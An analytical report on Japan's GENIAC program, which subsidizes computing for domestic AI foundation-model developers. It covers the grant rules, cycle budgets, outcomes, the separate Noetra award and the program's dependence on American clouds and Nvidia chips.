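# Criticisms and Assessments of GENIAC, Japan's Computing Subsidy for AI Developers

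## How GENIAC works and what it is for

GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, is a Japanese government program that pays part of the computing costs of companies and research groups developing AI models. It has run since February 2024. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets its policy, and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency that funds industrial research, selects the projects and pays them. The money comes from an older fund for "post-5G" telecommunications, so NEDO's calls for AI proposals begin with a passage on mobile networks.

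The grants are for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can use to build many applications. The most familiar are the language models behind chatbots, but GENIAC has also supported models of speech, video and molecules. Training a large foundation model can take hundreds or thousands of specialized processors (GPUs) running for weeks, and most Japanese startups cannot easily pay for that. When METI announced the program in *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024), it named computing as a major issue for companies and made the subsidy the core of its plan, which also included seminars with foreign experts and events to match developers with users.

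NEDO awards the computing grants in rounds, called cycles. In June 2026, METI announced the latest selection, of 16 projects, in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

| Cycle | Development period | Projects | NEDO's share, smaller firms | NEDO's share, large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–August 2024 | 10 | fixed amount | 1/2 |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | 20 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
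| 3 | August 2025–March 2026 | 23 or 24 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | from July 2026, for six months to a year | 16 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The Cycle 3 figure comes from subtracting the projects in Cycles 1 and 2 from the total for all three cycles. In *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, the METI official 秋元 (Akimoto, 2025) gave that total as 53. METI had listed 20 projects for Cycle 2, but only 19 presented results at the closing event (METI, 2025); the company alt Inc. did not. Cycle 3 therefore had 24 projects if the total excludes alt, or 23 if it includes it.

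METI now uses the GENIAC name for more than computing grants. In 2026 it began funding work to make factory data usable by AI and to develop robot models (METI, *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data*, 2026). It also runs a prize contest, worth up to 630 million yen this year (METI, *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest*, 2026). Most of the criticism concerns the computing grants.

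### From the proposal to the finished model

The current rules are in the call for Cycle 4 proposals, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), which was open from late January to mid-March 2026. Japanese companies, universities and similar bodies with a research base in Japan may apply, alone or together, and a foreign partner may join if the project needs its skills or facilities. The Cycle 3 call, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), explicitly allowed Japanese subsidiaries of foreign companies to apply if they kept the center of their model development in Japan.

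Applicants state which cloud company they expect to use, the exchange rate they assumed for any foreign-currency bill, and whether they will test the model with users. METI reviews the proposals first and NEDO second, with outside experts, and then a committee inside NEDO decides. The process is closed, but NEDO publishes the names of the reviewers and winners and tells rejected applicants why they failed. Reviewers consider how novel the idea is, how ambitious its measurable targets are, how realistic the computing estimate is, and the team's record, including its results in earlier cycles. In Cycle 4, applicants earn extra points for planning a trial with users, and more if the trial is with a company abroad. They also earn extra points for promising to raise wages. The trial user may be another division of the applicant's own company, and the grantee must supply the model free during the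 grant period, so a completed trial is fairly weak evidence of outside demand.

NEDO covers two-thirds of a selected startup's eligible costs and half of a large company's, and the company pays the rest. Cycle 4 has an overall budget of about 10 billion yen but no limit per project. Large companies can claim computing fees and data preparation by outside contractors. Smaller firms can also claim supplies, other outsourcing and some travel for trials abroad. Neither group can claim salaries, which is a little odd for a program that set out to train engineers.

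Cycle 1 was more generous to small firms but more rigid. It gave them a "fixed amount", which NEDO elsewhere equates with 100% support, but the state chose the supplier. The first call, METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI* (2023), said that NEDO would procure computing in bulk from Google Cloud. A second call in February 2024 offered servers from Microsoft. Its annex, METI's *計算リソースについて*, limited each company to 60 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips apiece, or 480 GPUs in total, for about three months. The company owed the fee for the whole period whether it used them or not.

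The hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies, relevant here are Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Since Cycle 2, grantees have found their own computing suppliers, whether hyperscalers or not. METI's Cycle 4 annex, *計算リソースについて*, excludes only academic and public research institutions as suppliers.

A project normally lasts six months. In Cycle 4 it can last up to a year, but only if the grantee trains a model from scratch, runs a trial with users and gets approval from an outside expert committee.

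Training a model from scratch means starting from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so none of the model's weights derive from another developer's. In further training, a developer takes an existing model, called the base model, and trains it on more data. The two main forms are continued pre-training, which uses a large additional body of text or other raw data, and fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of examples to shape the model for a task. Both are much cheaper than training from scratch, and both have become common because of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and, within the license, modify.

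Under the annex, GENIAC funds training from scratch, continued pre-training of any base model, including foreign ones, and fine-tuning of domestic models. Fine-tuning a foreign model alone does not qualify. METI's preview of the Cycle 3 call, *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, defines a model as "domestic" if its developer is registered and has a development base in Japan. Read literally, this definition depends on the developer, not the origin of the weights, so a Japanese company's model built from an American or Chinese one would seem to qualify.

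Grantees have to disclose rather little when their projects end. In Cycle 4, they must share what they learned about development and the results of any trial, as far as they can, through technical blogs or talks. NEDO does not require them to release the model, code or data. It did not in Cycle 3 either, but it gave credit in the scoring for opening models and code and for disclosing datasets. The Cycle 4 criteria mention only know-how and trial results. METI's preview for Cycle 3 also required grantees to publish benchmark scores after the project, on existing tests or their own.

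Grantees keep the intellectual property. If the model makes money, NEDO may ask for some or all of the grant back. Under the Cycle 3 rules, grantees report on their commercial progress every year for five years.

### What METI wants from it

The earliest aim, which METI set out in the 2023 call, was to cultivate highly skilled software developers in Japan while foundation models were still at an early stage. Slides from 2024 on the website of RIETI, a research institute attached to the ministry, described the task as catching up in developing large language models and building basic strength. The reasoning was that a country without its own developers would have less say over how it could use the technology and what it could invent with it.

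By this standard METI can point to some results. 鶴岡 (Tsuruoka, 2025), an official in the same office as Akimoto, said in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* that more than 300 people gained experience of model development in Cycle 1. That figure counts participants, not what they learned or whether they would have learned it anyway. Tomofumi Nakayama of Karakuri, a company that makes customer-support AI, said at a panel that many developers had emerged from large Cycle 1 projects, such as the one led by Professor Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, and now work in companies (METI, 2025). Nakayama is a grantee and was speaking at a GENIAC event, but his claim is specific enough to check.

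METI's second aim is to reduce the "digital deficit", Japan's net payments abroad for digital services. The ministry put it at 5.4 trillion yen for 2023 and 6.7 trillion for 2024. Akimoto warned that it could reach about 10 trillion yen in 2030, more than the 6.9 trillion that Japan spent on crude oil imports in 2021. This projection simply extends the growth of fiscal 2020 to 2023, so it is best read as an illustration. The deficit includes cloud fees, but also license payments for streamed video and music, and online advertising. Better Japanese AI models would not reduce most of the license and advertising payments. METI's case is mainly about the future. If Japanese businesses come to run on AI and buy all of it from abroad, the deficit will grow, but it will grow less if some of them buy from Japanese developers.

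That depends on companies using the models, which is the third aim and has become the dominant one. Akimoto described the purpose of Cycle 1 as building developers' basic strength, and that of Cycles 2 and 3 as developing foundation models with practical use in view. For Cycle 2, METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* included models for the anime industry, for pharmaceutical work and for reading business forms. At the start of Cycle 3, according to METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Kicks Off, Advancing Japan's Generative AI Ecosystem* (2025), grantees presented plans for models that would assist surgeons, manage construction sites and assess flood damage from satellite images. Nomura Research Institute planned to build medium-sized models for finance on top of several open-source ones. Some projects were still general-purpose, such as a Japanese language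 model from the e-commerce group Rakuten. But Takuya Watanabe, who directs METI's AI strategy office, told the same audience that the focus would be on real-world implementation, and METI has since renamed this part of GENIAC from the Generative AI Foundation Model Development Program to the Domain-Specific Model Development Program.

The argument for the change is that Japan cannot match the United States and China in computing but has valuable industrial data. Koki Shimada, whose company SyntheticGestalt uses GENIAC money to build models of molecules, argued at the panel in April 2025 that competing on raw resources is difficult, so Japan should apply AI in fields where it already excels, such as chemicals and materials. This argument is plausible, but it also suits his company's interests. It leaves open whether a specialized Japanese model will stay ahead of a general foreign one that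 keeps improving.

METI still supports general models. Watanabe also mentioned developing frontier AI in his Cycle 3 speech, and Akimoto's slides describe a domestic general-purpose model as important for security and the capacity to innovate. In June 2026 the ministry chose a corporate group including SoftBank for a much larger award. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reports that it may reach 1 trillion yen. The first installment, 387.3 billion yen, is for a domestic foundation model to control robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). METI's list of key GENIAC initiatives does not include this award.

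Many people who write about GENIAC have a more demanding goal in mind, sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. Watanabe came close to this when he said that a key aim of the program was to have generative AI as a core capability within Japan. The grant rules require much less, since they allow foreign base models and foreign clouds. The verdict on a project can therefore depend heavily on which aim it is judged by. For example, a startup might rent American servers, continue training a Chinese open-weight model and produce a tool that Japanese hospitals like. The project would have trained some engineers, put AI to use and perhaps kept a few future payments in Japan while sending others abroad, but it would have failed to produce sovereign AI.

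Critics say that GENIAC's budgets are tiny compared with those of American and Chinese laboratories, and that NEDO spreads the money over too many projects. They also object that much of the money goes to foreign cloud companies and chipmakers, and that some grantees adapt foreign models instead of training their own, a criticism aimed mainly at Rakuten AI 3.0.

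## The size of the budget and its division among many projects

GENIAC began with 29 billion yen (about 190 million dollars at 150 yen to the dollar, roughly the 2024 rate), which the government set aside for AI development in its fiscal 2023 supplementary budget. According to METI's slides from September 2024, the money was for computing grants and for trials to bring together model developers and companies with useful data. The same budget gave more than five times as much to building computing facilities in Japan.

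Cycle 1 accounted for about a third of the 29 billion yen. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024) reported that the first seven grantees could use a Google supercomputer "virtually for free". METI then added three more grantees with a much smaller budget.

| Selection | Budget (billion yen) | Projects | Average (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1, first call | 8.45 | 7 | 1,207 |
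| Cycle 1, second call | 1.0 | 3 | 333 |
| Cycle 4 | about 10 | 16 | about 625 |

The cost of Cycles 2 and 3 is harder to determine. METI's June 2026 interim evaluation of GENIAC's parent fund, *中間評価報告書* (2026), reported spending only for the fund as a whole. The fund received 2.78 trillion yen between fiscal 2019 and 2025. About 1.7 trillion yen of research money went to one company, Rapidus, which is trying to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. GENIAC's original 29 billion yen is about 1% of the fund, so the program is small by METI's standards. Its prize contest adds little. According to the Cabinet Office's *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要*, the first contest offered 780 million yen. That is less than an average Cycle 1 grant.

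The average grant across all ten Cycle 1 grantees was 945 million yen, and the average has since fallen by about a third. Project budgets have probably fallen less, because startups in Cycle 1 paid nothing toward eligible costs, whereas a startup that receives 625 million yen in Cycle 4 must add about 310 million of its own.

### Comparison with foreign laboratories

GENIAC's grants are mainly for computing, so they are most fairly compared with a foreign laboratory's spending on computing for research and training, excluding the cost of serving users. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and training in 2024, and another 2 billion on serving users. The Japanese government budgeted about 63 million dollars for Cycle 1's ten grantees that year, so OpenAI's spending on research and training was roughly 80 times as large.

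The later figures are harder to compare with GENIAC's budget. The Information reported that OpenAI spent 6.7 billion dollars on research and development in the first half of 2025, but that figure includes salaries, which GENIAC's computing grants exclude. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, planned about 160 billion yuan (23 billion dollars) of capital spending for 2026. Much of the equipment this buys will serve users, but even if only a tenth of the spending went to developing models, that would be nearly 40 times the budget of Cycle 4.

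METI has never really disputed the gap. In its 2024 slides, it noted that about 3,000 users shared the country's largest public AI computer, while the developers of the world's leading models had apparently used more than ten times that machine's capacity. The dispute is over what the gap implies, since a program that is tiny compared with OpenAI can still give each grantee enough computing for something worthwhile.

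### What one grant could buy

Computing is usually measured in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. For the first call, METI told applicants to assume a price of 14 million yen a month for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,400 yen (16 dollars) per GPU-hour. The price was provisional and included a 10% margin for other computing costs and currency movements, so grantees may have paid less. At this price, the average Cycle 1 grant of 945 million yen would buy about 394,000 GPU-hours.

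A useful yardstick is V3, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export controls. It has slower connections between chips but is otherwise similar enough for a rough comparison.

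| Cycle 1 computing | Cost at METI's price (billion yen) | GPU-hours | Share of V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 servers for two months | 0.9 | 374,000 | 13% |
| Average grant | 0.945 | 394,000 | 14% |
| 50 servers for six months | 4.2 | 1.75 million | 63% |
| 100 servers for six months | 8.4 | 3.50 million | 126% |
| All of Cycle 1 | 9.45 | 3.94 million | 141% |

METI offered the server allocations shown in the table. Its standard packages were 50 servers for the full six months, or 31 or 32 servers for the last two months. An ambitious applicant could ask for up to 100 servers, though at the provisional price this would have used nearly all of the first call's budget.

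The average Cycle 1 grant bought about a seventh of the computing behind DeepSeek's V3, yet it was worth slightly more, about 6.3 million dollars against the well-known figure of about 5.6 million for V3. This is because DeepSeek valued its GPU-hours at 2 dollars each, while METI assumed a price eight times higher. DeepSeek's figure was an assumed rental rate for chips in its own cluster, whereas METI was renting a large block of scarce chips for a few months. Still, the comparison suggests that cheaper computing might have helped the early grantees as much as a much bigger budget. Since Cycle 2, grantees have been free to look for cheaper computing themselves.

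The 5.6 million dollar figure is also much less than V3 cost to create. DeepSeek said that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part contributes. A laboratory usually trains many smaller models in this way before a final training run, and abandons some runs that go wrong or disappoint. All of this uses GPU-hours, as does training the earlier models from which the team learned its methods. Salaries and buying the chips are further costs. Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released. If DeepSeek used only as much computing on experiments as on the final run, the average GENIAC grant would cover 7% of the total, and a grantee has to pay for its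 own experiments too.

On this evidence, the critics are right that an average grant was far too small to produce a general model of V3's class. It is less clear that GENIAC as a whole was too small. If METI had given Cycle 1's entire budget to one team, the money would have covered V3's final training run, with nearly 30% left over for experiments. That team would also have needed DeepSeek's skill in training efficiently, and METI started GENIAC partly because it thought Japan had too few people with such skills.

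The grants look more adequate for smaller models. METI cites a project that developed models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for less than 100 million yen, about a tenth of the average Cycle 1 grant. Such models may be affordable to train but still not good enough to compete.

### One large project or many small ones

The argument against many small grants is that if a competitive general model needs several million GPU-hours, ten teams with a few hundred thousand each will produce none, however well they work. The teams also repeat much of the same preparation, such as collecting and cleaning Japanese text, and compete for the same engineers. Their projects also overlap in purpose. In Cycle 3 alone, Ricoh, Stockmark and Sansan each developed a model for reading documents.

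METI once planned a more selective program. Its fiscal 2024 budget request included 370 million yen to support foundation models over three years, narrowing the recipients in stages until only globally competitive developers remained. The request did not mention GENIAC by name, but the program was meant for the same kind of companies. GENIAC instead grew from 10 projects in Cycle 1 to 20 in Cycle 2 and 24 in Cycle 3 (the interim evaluation's count), then fell to 16 in Cycle 4.

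Some companies won support repeatedly. The 53 projects in the evaluation belong to about 37 companies and institutions, and five of these won in all three cycles: ABEJA, Kotoba Technologies, Preferred Networks (in Cycle 1 through its subsidiary Preferred Elements), Stockmark and Turing. Missing a target did not rule out further support. Turing, which works on self-driving cars, missed its target in Cycle 1 and won twice more. Kotoba, a speech company, missed its target in Cycle 2 and won again in Cycle 3. There can be good reasons to back a company after a failure, especially in research.

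Officials have defended dividing the budget among many projects mainly as a way to raise skills. In its 2024 slides, METI presented the know-how and models published from Cycle 1 as a way to raise development ability across Japan, including at companies that won no grant. A single large project would train fewer teams, and its owner would have more reason to keep its findings private.

Their other argument is that many projects are needed to build specialized models. According to slides on the website of the agriculture ministry, MAFF, AI developers are running out of text on the internet, while about 60% of the world's data comes from workplaces and other sites of activity, and much of that is not yet in a form that AI can use. Factories, hospitals and building sites hold different data and need different models, so no single project is the obvious one to fund. This is a decent reason to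 fund many projects, but it does not justify funding several models that read office documents.

One can also see the grants as a way to spread risk in a fast-moving field. If METI had put all of Cycle 1 into one general language model, the team would have finished in August 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released V3 with open weights, and Japanese companies could have downloaded a strong general model for free. Small grants limit the loss from such surprises, but they are worthwhile only if the funder finds out which projects are working and gives them more money. Hideki Wakabayashi, a professor at Kumamoto University who sat on the interim evaluation's panel, complained that METI had not looked at the fund as a portfolio in terms of risk, return and time. METI replied that it already set research themes with these in mind and would continue to do so.

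### What the grants have produced

The most systematic evidence is the evaluation's list of which projects met their targets.

| Cycle | Met target | Missed target | On schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | – |
| 3 | – | – | 24 |

Of the 29 completed projects, 22 (76%) succeeded, slightly below METI's fund-wide target of 80%. The large improvement from Cycle 1 to Cycle 2 is hard to interpret because grantees may have become more capable or learned to promise less. METI does not publish applicants' proposed interim milestones. It attributed missed targets across the fund to outside causes such as world events, which is a weak explanation for a six-month project to train a model.

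Members of the evaluation panel were unhappy with this kind of measure. Their comments cover the whole fund, including its chip and telecommunications projects, but apply to GENIAC at least as well. Atsushi Akisawa, a professor at Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, said the many separate themes made the results hard to understand. He also thought METI should measure improvements in technology and competitiveness, not the share of projects that met their own targets. Emiko Hamada, a director of the ceramics company NGK, accepted that the totals might look good but said METI had not shown "whether the results expected of a national project were obtained".

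Wakabayashi asked for sales and gross profit. METI refused, saying it must keep individual companies' affairs confidential. This is a weak answer, since METI could publish a total for all grantees without identifying any of them. Before GENIAC began, METI had itself used sales to define success. The final test in its fiscal 2024 request was whether sales in related businesses exceeded the budget. If METI applied that test to GENIAC and published the result, it would settle much of the argument.

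METI's goal for commercial use is that companies put at least half of the fund's technologies to practical use about three years after the projects end, which for Cycle 1 is 2027. Until then, the evidence on business outcomes is largely individual cases, whose success or failure is hard to attribute to GENIAC.

Sakana AI is the best-known success among GENIAC grantees. The Tokyo company, whose founders include former Google researchers, announced in November 2025 that it had raised about 20 billion yen at a valuation of about 400 billion yen. But it missed its GENIAC target in Cycle 1 and received no grant in Cycles 2 or 3. Its founders and later work probably attracted the investors, and a six-month grant can have played only a modest part in their decision.

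The worst case is alt Inc., which appeared in METI's list of Cycle 2 grantees but is missing from the evaluation. In July 2025, outside investigators reported that alt had recorded large amounts of fictitious sales, and the company filed for court protection from its creditors. One bad grantee is weak evidence about the other 19, but the case does show a drawback of dividing the budget among many projects, since NEDO has to examine the business of every small company it selects. The division also limited NEDO's exposure, because alt had only one of the 20 projects.

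The evidence on skills is a bit better, but thinner than expected given the program's original aim. Officials count more than 300 people who gained experience in Cycle 1, and a grantee has described engineers moving from the big projects into companies. When two panel members asked in 2026 what the fund had done to train people, METI described its courses for chip designers. Elsewhere, it mentioned GENIAC's seminars and study groups as a way of spreading know-how, but gave no data on what participants had learned or where they now work.

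### The separate bet on Noetra

In June 2026, METI made a much larger award to Noetra, a company that SoftBank and other firms founded to develop AI models in Japan. The first 387.3 billion yen, for fiscal 2026, is nearly 40 times the budget of Cycle 4. The award totals up to 1 trillion yen over five years, and Chen (2026) reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* that the later payments depend on progress.

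This brings Noetra closer to what the foreign laboratories were recently spending. The first year's money is about 2.4 billion dollars, half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. Spread evenly, the full trillion yen would come to about 1.2 billion dollars a year, so Noetra could not sustain its first-year spending on public money alone.

Noetra is to build a multimodal foundation model, one that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. Noetra plans to start with a model for language and reasoning in fiscal 2026, have one that processes all these kinds of data together by fiscal 2028, and move on to models that understand physical space by fiscal 2030. The models are intended mainly for robots. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model,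 10 million AI robots* (2026). Noetra has 44 investors, including Sony, NEC and Honda, and intends to make its models available to others in stages.

With this award, METI has done what the critics of small grants wanted, and the sum is far larger than GENIAC's whole original budget. Officials did not present the award as an answer to GENIAC's critics, however. Tuoi Tre News reported that the aim was to give Japanese companies a widely available model and help the country catch up with the United States and China. Akimoto had already made the ministry's case for a domestic general-purpose model in November 2025.

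Noetra may also be the best evidence for GENIAC's value as training. Preferred Networks is supplying engineers, and Sakana AI, Rakuten and Fujitsu, all former grantees, are among the participating companies. The Matsuo Institute, which has ties to the University of Tokyo laboratory that led a Cycle 1 project, is also participating. If people who first trained large models with GENIAC's money go on to run Noetra's, the small grants will have prepared them for the large one. Establishing this would require information about individual engineers, because these organizations were working on AI before GENIAC existed, and SoftBank and NEC have experience of their own.

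METI and MAFF both describe GENIAC and the multimodal model as separate forms of support. In METI's scheme, models like Noetra's serve as a common base, while GENIAC supports models for particular industries and the data they need. However, GENIAC's newer grants for robot models, which cover machines and salaries as well as computing, overlap with Noetra's work in the field where METI is now spending the most.

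## Reliance on foreign clouds and chips

American cloud companies supplied computing for about two-thirds of the projects in GENIAC's first three cycles, and the true share is probably higher because the suppliers for many of the other projects are not public.

In Cycle 1 METI picked Google and then Microsoft, so American companies supplied all the subsidized computing. In Cycle 2 every applicant had to arrange its own supplier, but could also ask for servers that METI would buy in bulk. METI's rules of July 2024 named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the seller and offered each grantee up to 100 servers of the kind rented in Cycle 1. METI dropped the bulk purchase in Cycle 3.

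The best figures for Cycles 2 and 3 come from Yoshitaka Haribara, an engineer at AWS Japan, who said in slides from December 2025 that 13 grantees had chosen AWS in each cycle. METI's offer may have helped AWS in Cycle 2, but AWS won as many customers in Cycle 3 without it.

| Cycle | Who chose the supplier | Known suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | METI | Google (7 of 10 projects), Microsoft (3) |
| 2 | Grantees, with an optional bulk purchase from AWS | AWS (13 of 20), Google (at least 1) |
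| 3 | Grantees | AWS (13 of 24), Rakuten's own cluster (1) |
| 4 | Grantees | Sakura Internet (at least 1 of 16) |

These are counts of customers, not spending, and one large project can use more computing than several small ones. The Google customer in Cycle 2 was Woven by Toyota, which trained a model to understand video of cities. According to METI's *GENIAC to Further Support Generative AI Development in Japan* (2025), the company used Google's system for running programs across many servers. It may also have used AWS.

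There are no comparable totals for Google, Microsoft or Japanese providers after Cycle 1. NEDO must have most of the information, since it asks applicants which cloud company they expect to use. But its list of Cycle 4 winners, *「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, gives only the projects and the companies. Adding each project's cloud provider to that list would take little effort and would show how much of the program runs on foreign clouds.

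OECD's *GENIAC* (2026), an entry in the organization's policy database, says that grantees use GPU clusters "operated on domestic infrastructure". That is false of Cycle 1 if "domestic" means Japanese-owned. It could be true if "domestic" only means located in Japan, but METI's rules for Cycles 3 and 4 do not require even that. The entry also names Sakura Internet and SoftBank among the early grantees. Neither is among the ten companies and institutions that METI (2024) lists as presenting results at the end of Cycle 1, or among the Cycle 2 grantees. Both received money from a different METI program for building computing facilities, and SoftBank also has a GENIAC contract to collect data. The OECD may have mixed these up.

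### Owners, locations and chips

A rented server can be foreign because a foreign company owns it, because it is located abroad, or because its chips come from abroad. Moving to a Japanese provider would address only some of the resulting risks.

Paying foreign-owned providers sends money abroad, although the program is meant to reduce the digital deficit. The sums are small, since Cycle 1's entire budget was about 0.14% of the 2024 deficit of 6.7 trillion yen. Using a Japanese provider would also save less than it appears to, because that provider has to import its chips. Part of the money would still go to Nvidia, but the official figure would improve because the digital deficit covers services, not hardware.

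Grantees that pay in dollars also face currency risk. If a startup budgets at 150 yen to the dollar and the yen falls to 165, its computing bill in yen rises by 10%. METI lets applicants account for this in their budgets. A Japanese provider that charges in yen would protect a grantee from this risk during a six-month project, though it would probably pass on higher chip prices eventually.

The legal risk is harder to quantify. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in another country. In an extreme case, the US government could also order a cloud company to stop serving a customer. How much this matters depends on the project. Direava, which develops models for surgery and is on AWS's list for Cycle 3, has more reason to worry than a company training on public web pages. Using a Japanese provider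 would remove most of this risk, unless the provider did enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction.

For training alone, the danger of losing access is temporary. A developer can copy a partly trained model to other machines. The National Institute of Informatics, a Cycle 1 grantee, planned to do roughly this with its 172-billion-parameter model, whose training was to continue after the institute's time on Google's machines ended. Companies that build a product around a foreign cloud have a longer-lasting problem, because they need computing for as long as customers use the product.

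Akimoto argued that computing for AI needs to be in Japan to protect data, ease the digital deficit and keep delays short. Servers in Japan keep data under Japanese law, but if an American company owns them, they would still be within reach of American orders. Short delays matter for a robot waiting for instructions but very little for training, and METI acknowledged in slides from September 2024 that AI data centers generally need them less than ordinary ones do. The location argument therefore supports running models in Japan more strongly than it supports GENIAC's grants, which mostly pay for training.

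GENIAC depends on foreign suppliers most heavily for chips. METI specified Nvidia's H100 in Cycle 1 and for the bulk purchase in Cycle 2. Nvidia is American and relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its advanced chips, so Japan is exposed to American export controls, disruption in Taiwan and ordinary shortages. American controls have mainly been aimed at China, and a ban on sales to Japan, an ally, seems unlikely. Shortages are a more realistic worry, and METI set the 60-server cap in Cycle 1's second call because supply was limited.

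Using a Japanese cloud would leave all of these risks in place, since it buys the same chips, but the damage would come more slowly. A foreign cloud company can close an account in a day. Chips already in a Japanese data center would keep working after an export ban, and the harm would grow as they aged and competitors bought newer ones.

In Cycle 2, the customer-support company Karakuri ran preliminary experiments on Trainium, an alternative to Nvidia's chips that Amazon designed and rents out through AWS. This made Karakuri less reliant on Nvidia but more reliant on Amazon, which is also an American company.

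### Why METI used American clouds

METI's main answer is that Japan did not have enough computing capacity of its own. Its 2024 slides called the country's supply of AI computing "overwhelmingly" short. The largest domestic system was the publicly owned ABCI, at 0.8 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second).

A rough calculation supports METI. At the provisional price it gave applicants, Cycle 1's budget would have paid for about 900 H100s running continuously for six months. Their combined peak speed would be about 0.9 exaflops, slightly more than ABCI's, so ABCI would not have been enough even with no other users.

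METI also wanted to start quickly. The first grantees could begin on February 15, 2024, less than two weeks after METI announced their names. Most of the domestic facilities it was subsidizing did not exist yet, and waiting for them would probably have delayed the program by about a year while foreign models were improving quickly.

Some grantees had their own reasons to prefer a cloud. The marine research agency JAMSTEC runs the Earth Simulator supercomputer, but the machine had only 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Daisuke Matsuoka, who led the agency's Cycle 2 project, explained in METI's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) that the supercomputer is leased for several years at a time, so JAMSTEC cannot always get new chips. He wanted the latest GPUs and the freedom to add more at each stage of development. These are good reasons to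 rent, but a Japanese cloud with enough modern chips would have met his needs equally well.

The argument about technical support applies more specifically to the big American companies. Training a large model requires dividing the work among hundreds of chips that constantly exchange results, and a bad setup can leave many idle. DataGrid, which makes image and video models, reported slow distributed training in Cycle 2 and had to rework its infrastructure. At the end of Cycle 1, Kazuyuki Takada, a NEDO director, thanked the hyperscalers for planning the computing and dealing with problems within six months.

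In 2023, before GENIAC existed, AWS ran its own support program for 17 Japanese developers of language models, 12 of which trained on AWS's Trainium chips. Stockmark and Karakuri took part, and both were later AWS customers in GENIAC's third cycle. Haribara lists three kinds of support: engineering help, contact with other developers, and help selling the finished model. Karakuri, for instance, learned how to offer its products on AWS's online marketplace.

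AWS is promoting itself here, but the help seems real and would be valuable to a startup with six months to finish a model. It also ties the startup more closely to AWS, and the subsidy pays for part of that relationship. A company that trains on Amazon's servers, adapts its software to Amazon's chips and finds customers through Amazon's marketplace will have trouble leaving.

### Building computing capacity in Japan

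METI was trying to reduce this dependence while it was renting from Google. Under a separate cloud computing program, it approved subsidies for six Japanese projects from the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget. The subsidies total up to about 115 billion yen, nearly four times GENIAC's original budget.

| Recipient | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| SoftBank | 42.1 |
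| KDDI | 10.2 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 7.7 |
| Rutilea and AI Fukushima | 2.6 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.9 |

The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that METI would pay up to half of the companies' investment to reduce reliance on American providers. SoftBank also won up to 30 billion yen from another METI scheme for a data center in Tomakomai, Hokkaido.

Capacity has grown quickly. According to METI's November 2025 slides, companies had installed about 9.8 exaflops under the cloud program by March 2025, roughly 12 times ABCI's capacity in 2024. METI expects 60 exaflops by March 2028. In August 2025, KDDI, Sakura Internet and Highreso agreed to work together to meet demand for GPUs (SAKURA internet's *News Release*). But demand has also been growing. In an Asia Times survey of Japan's AI policy, Atsushi Sumikawa put the country's self-sufficiency in GPU cloud services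 at only 30%.

The government also replaced ABCI with ABCI 3.0, which opened to companies and universities in January 2025 and has a peak speed of about 6.2 exaflops. Sumikawa reports that it cost 36 billion yen and that the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with Nvidia chips.

GENIAC grantees cannot spend their grants on ABCI because it belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and METI has barred academic and public research institutions as suppliers since Cycle 2. METI does not explain the ban in its rules. It may want to avoid subsidizing the same computing twice, or to leave ABCI free for researchers. The ban excludes the one large Japanese system that the state controls directly, and it pushes grantees toward commercial clouds, where the American companies are strongest.

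METI also has not used the grants to bring customers to the Japanese clouds it subsidizes. The rules for Cycle 3 and Cycle 4 include no preference for these clouds. NEDO's scoring for Cycle 4 gives extra points to companies with government certificates for supporting women and parents at work, but none for using a domestic cloud. Reviewers check that an applicant's supplier is likely to deliver on time, which may favor large, established companies.

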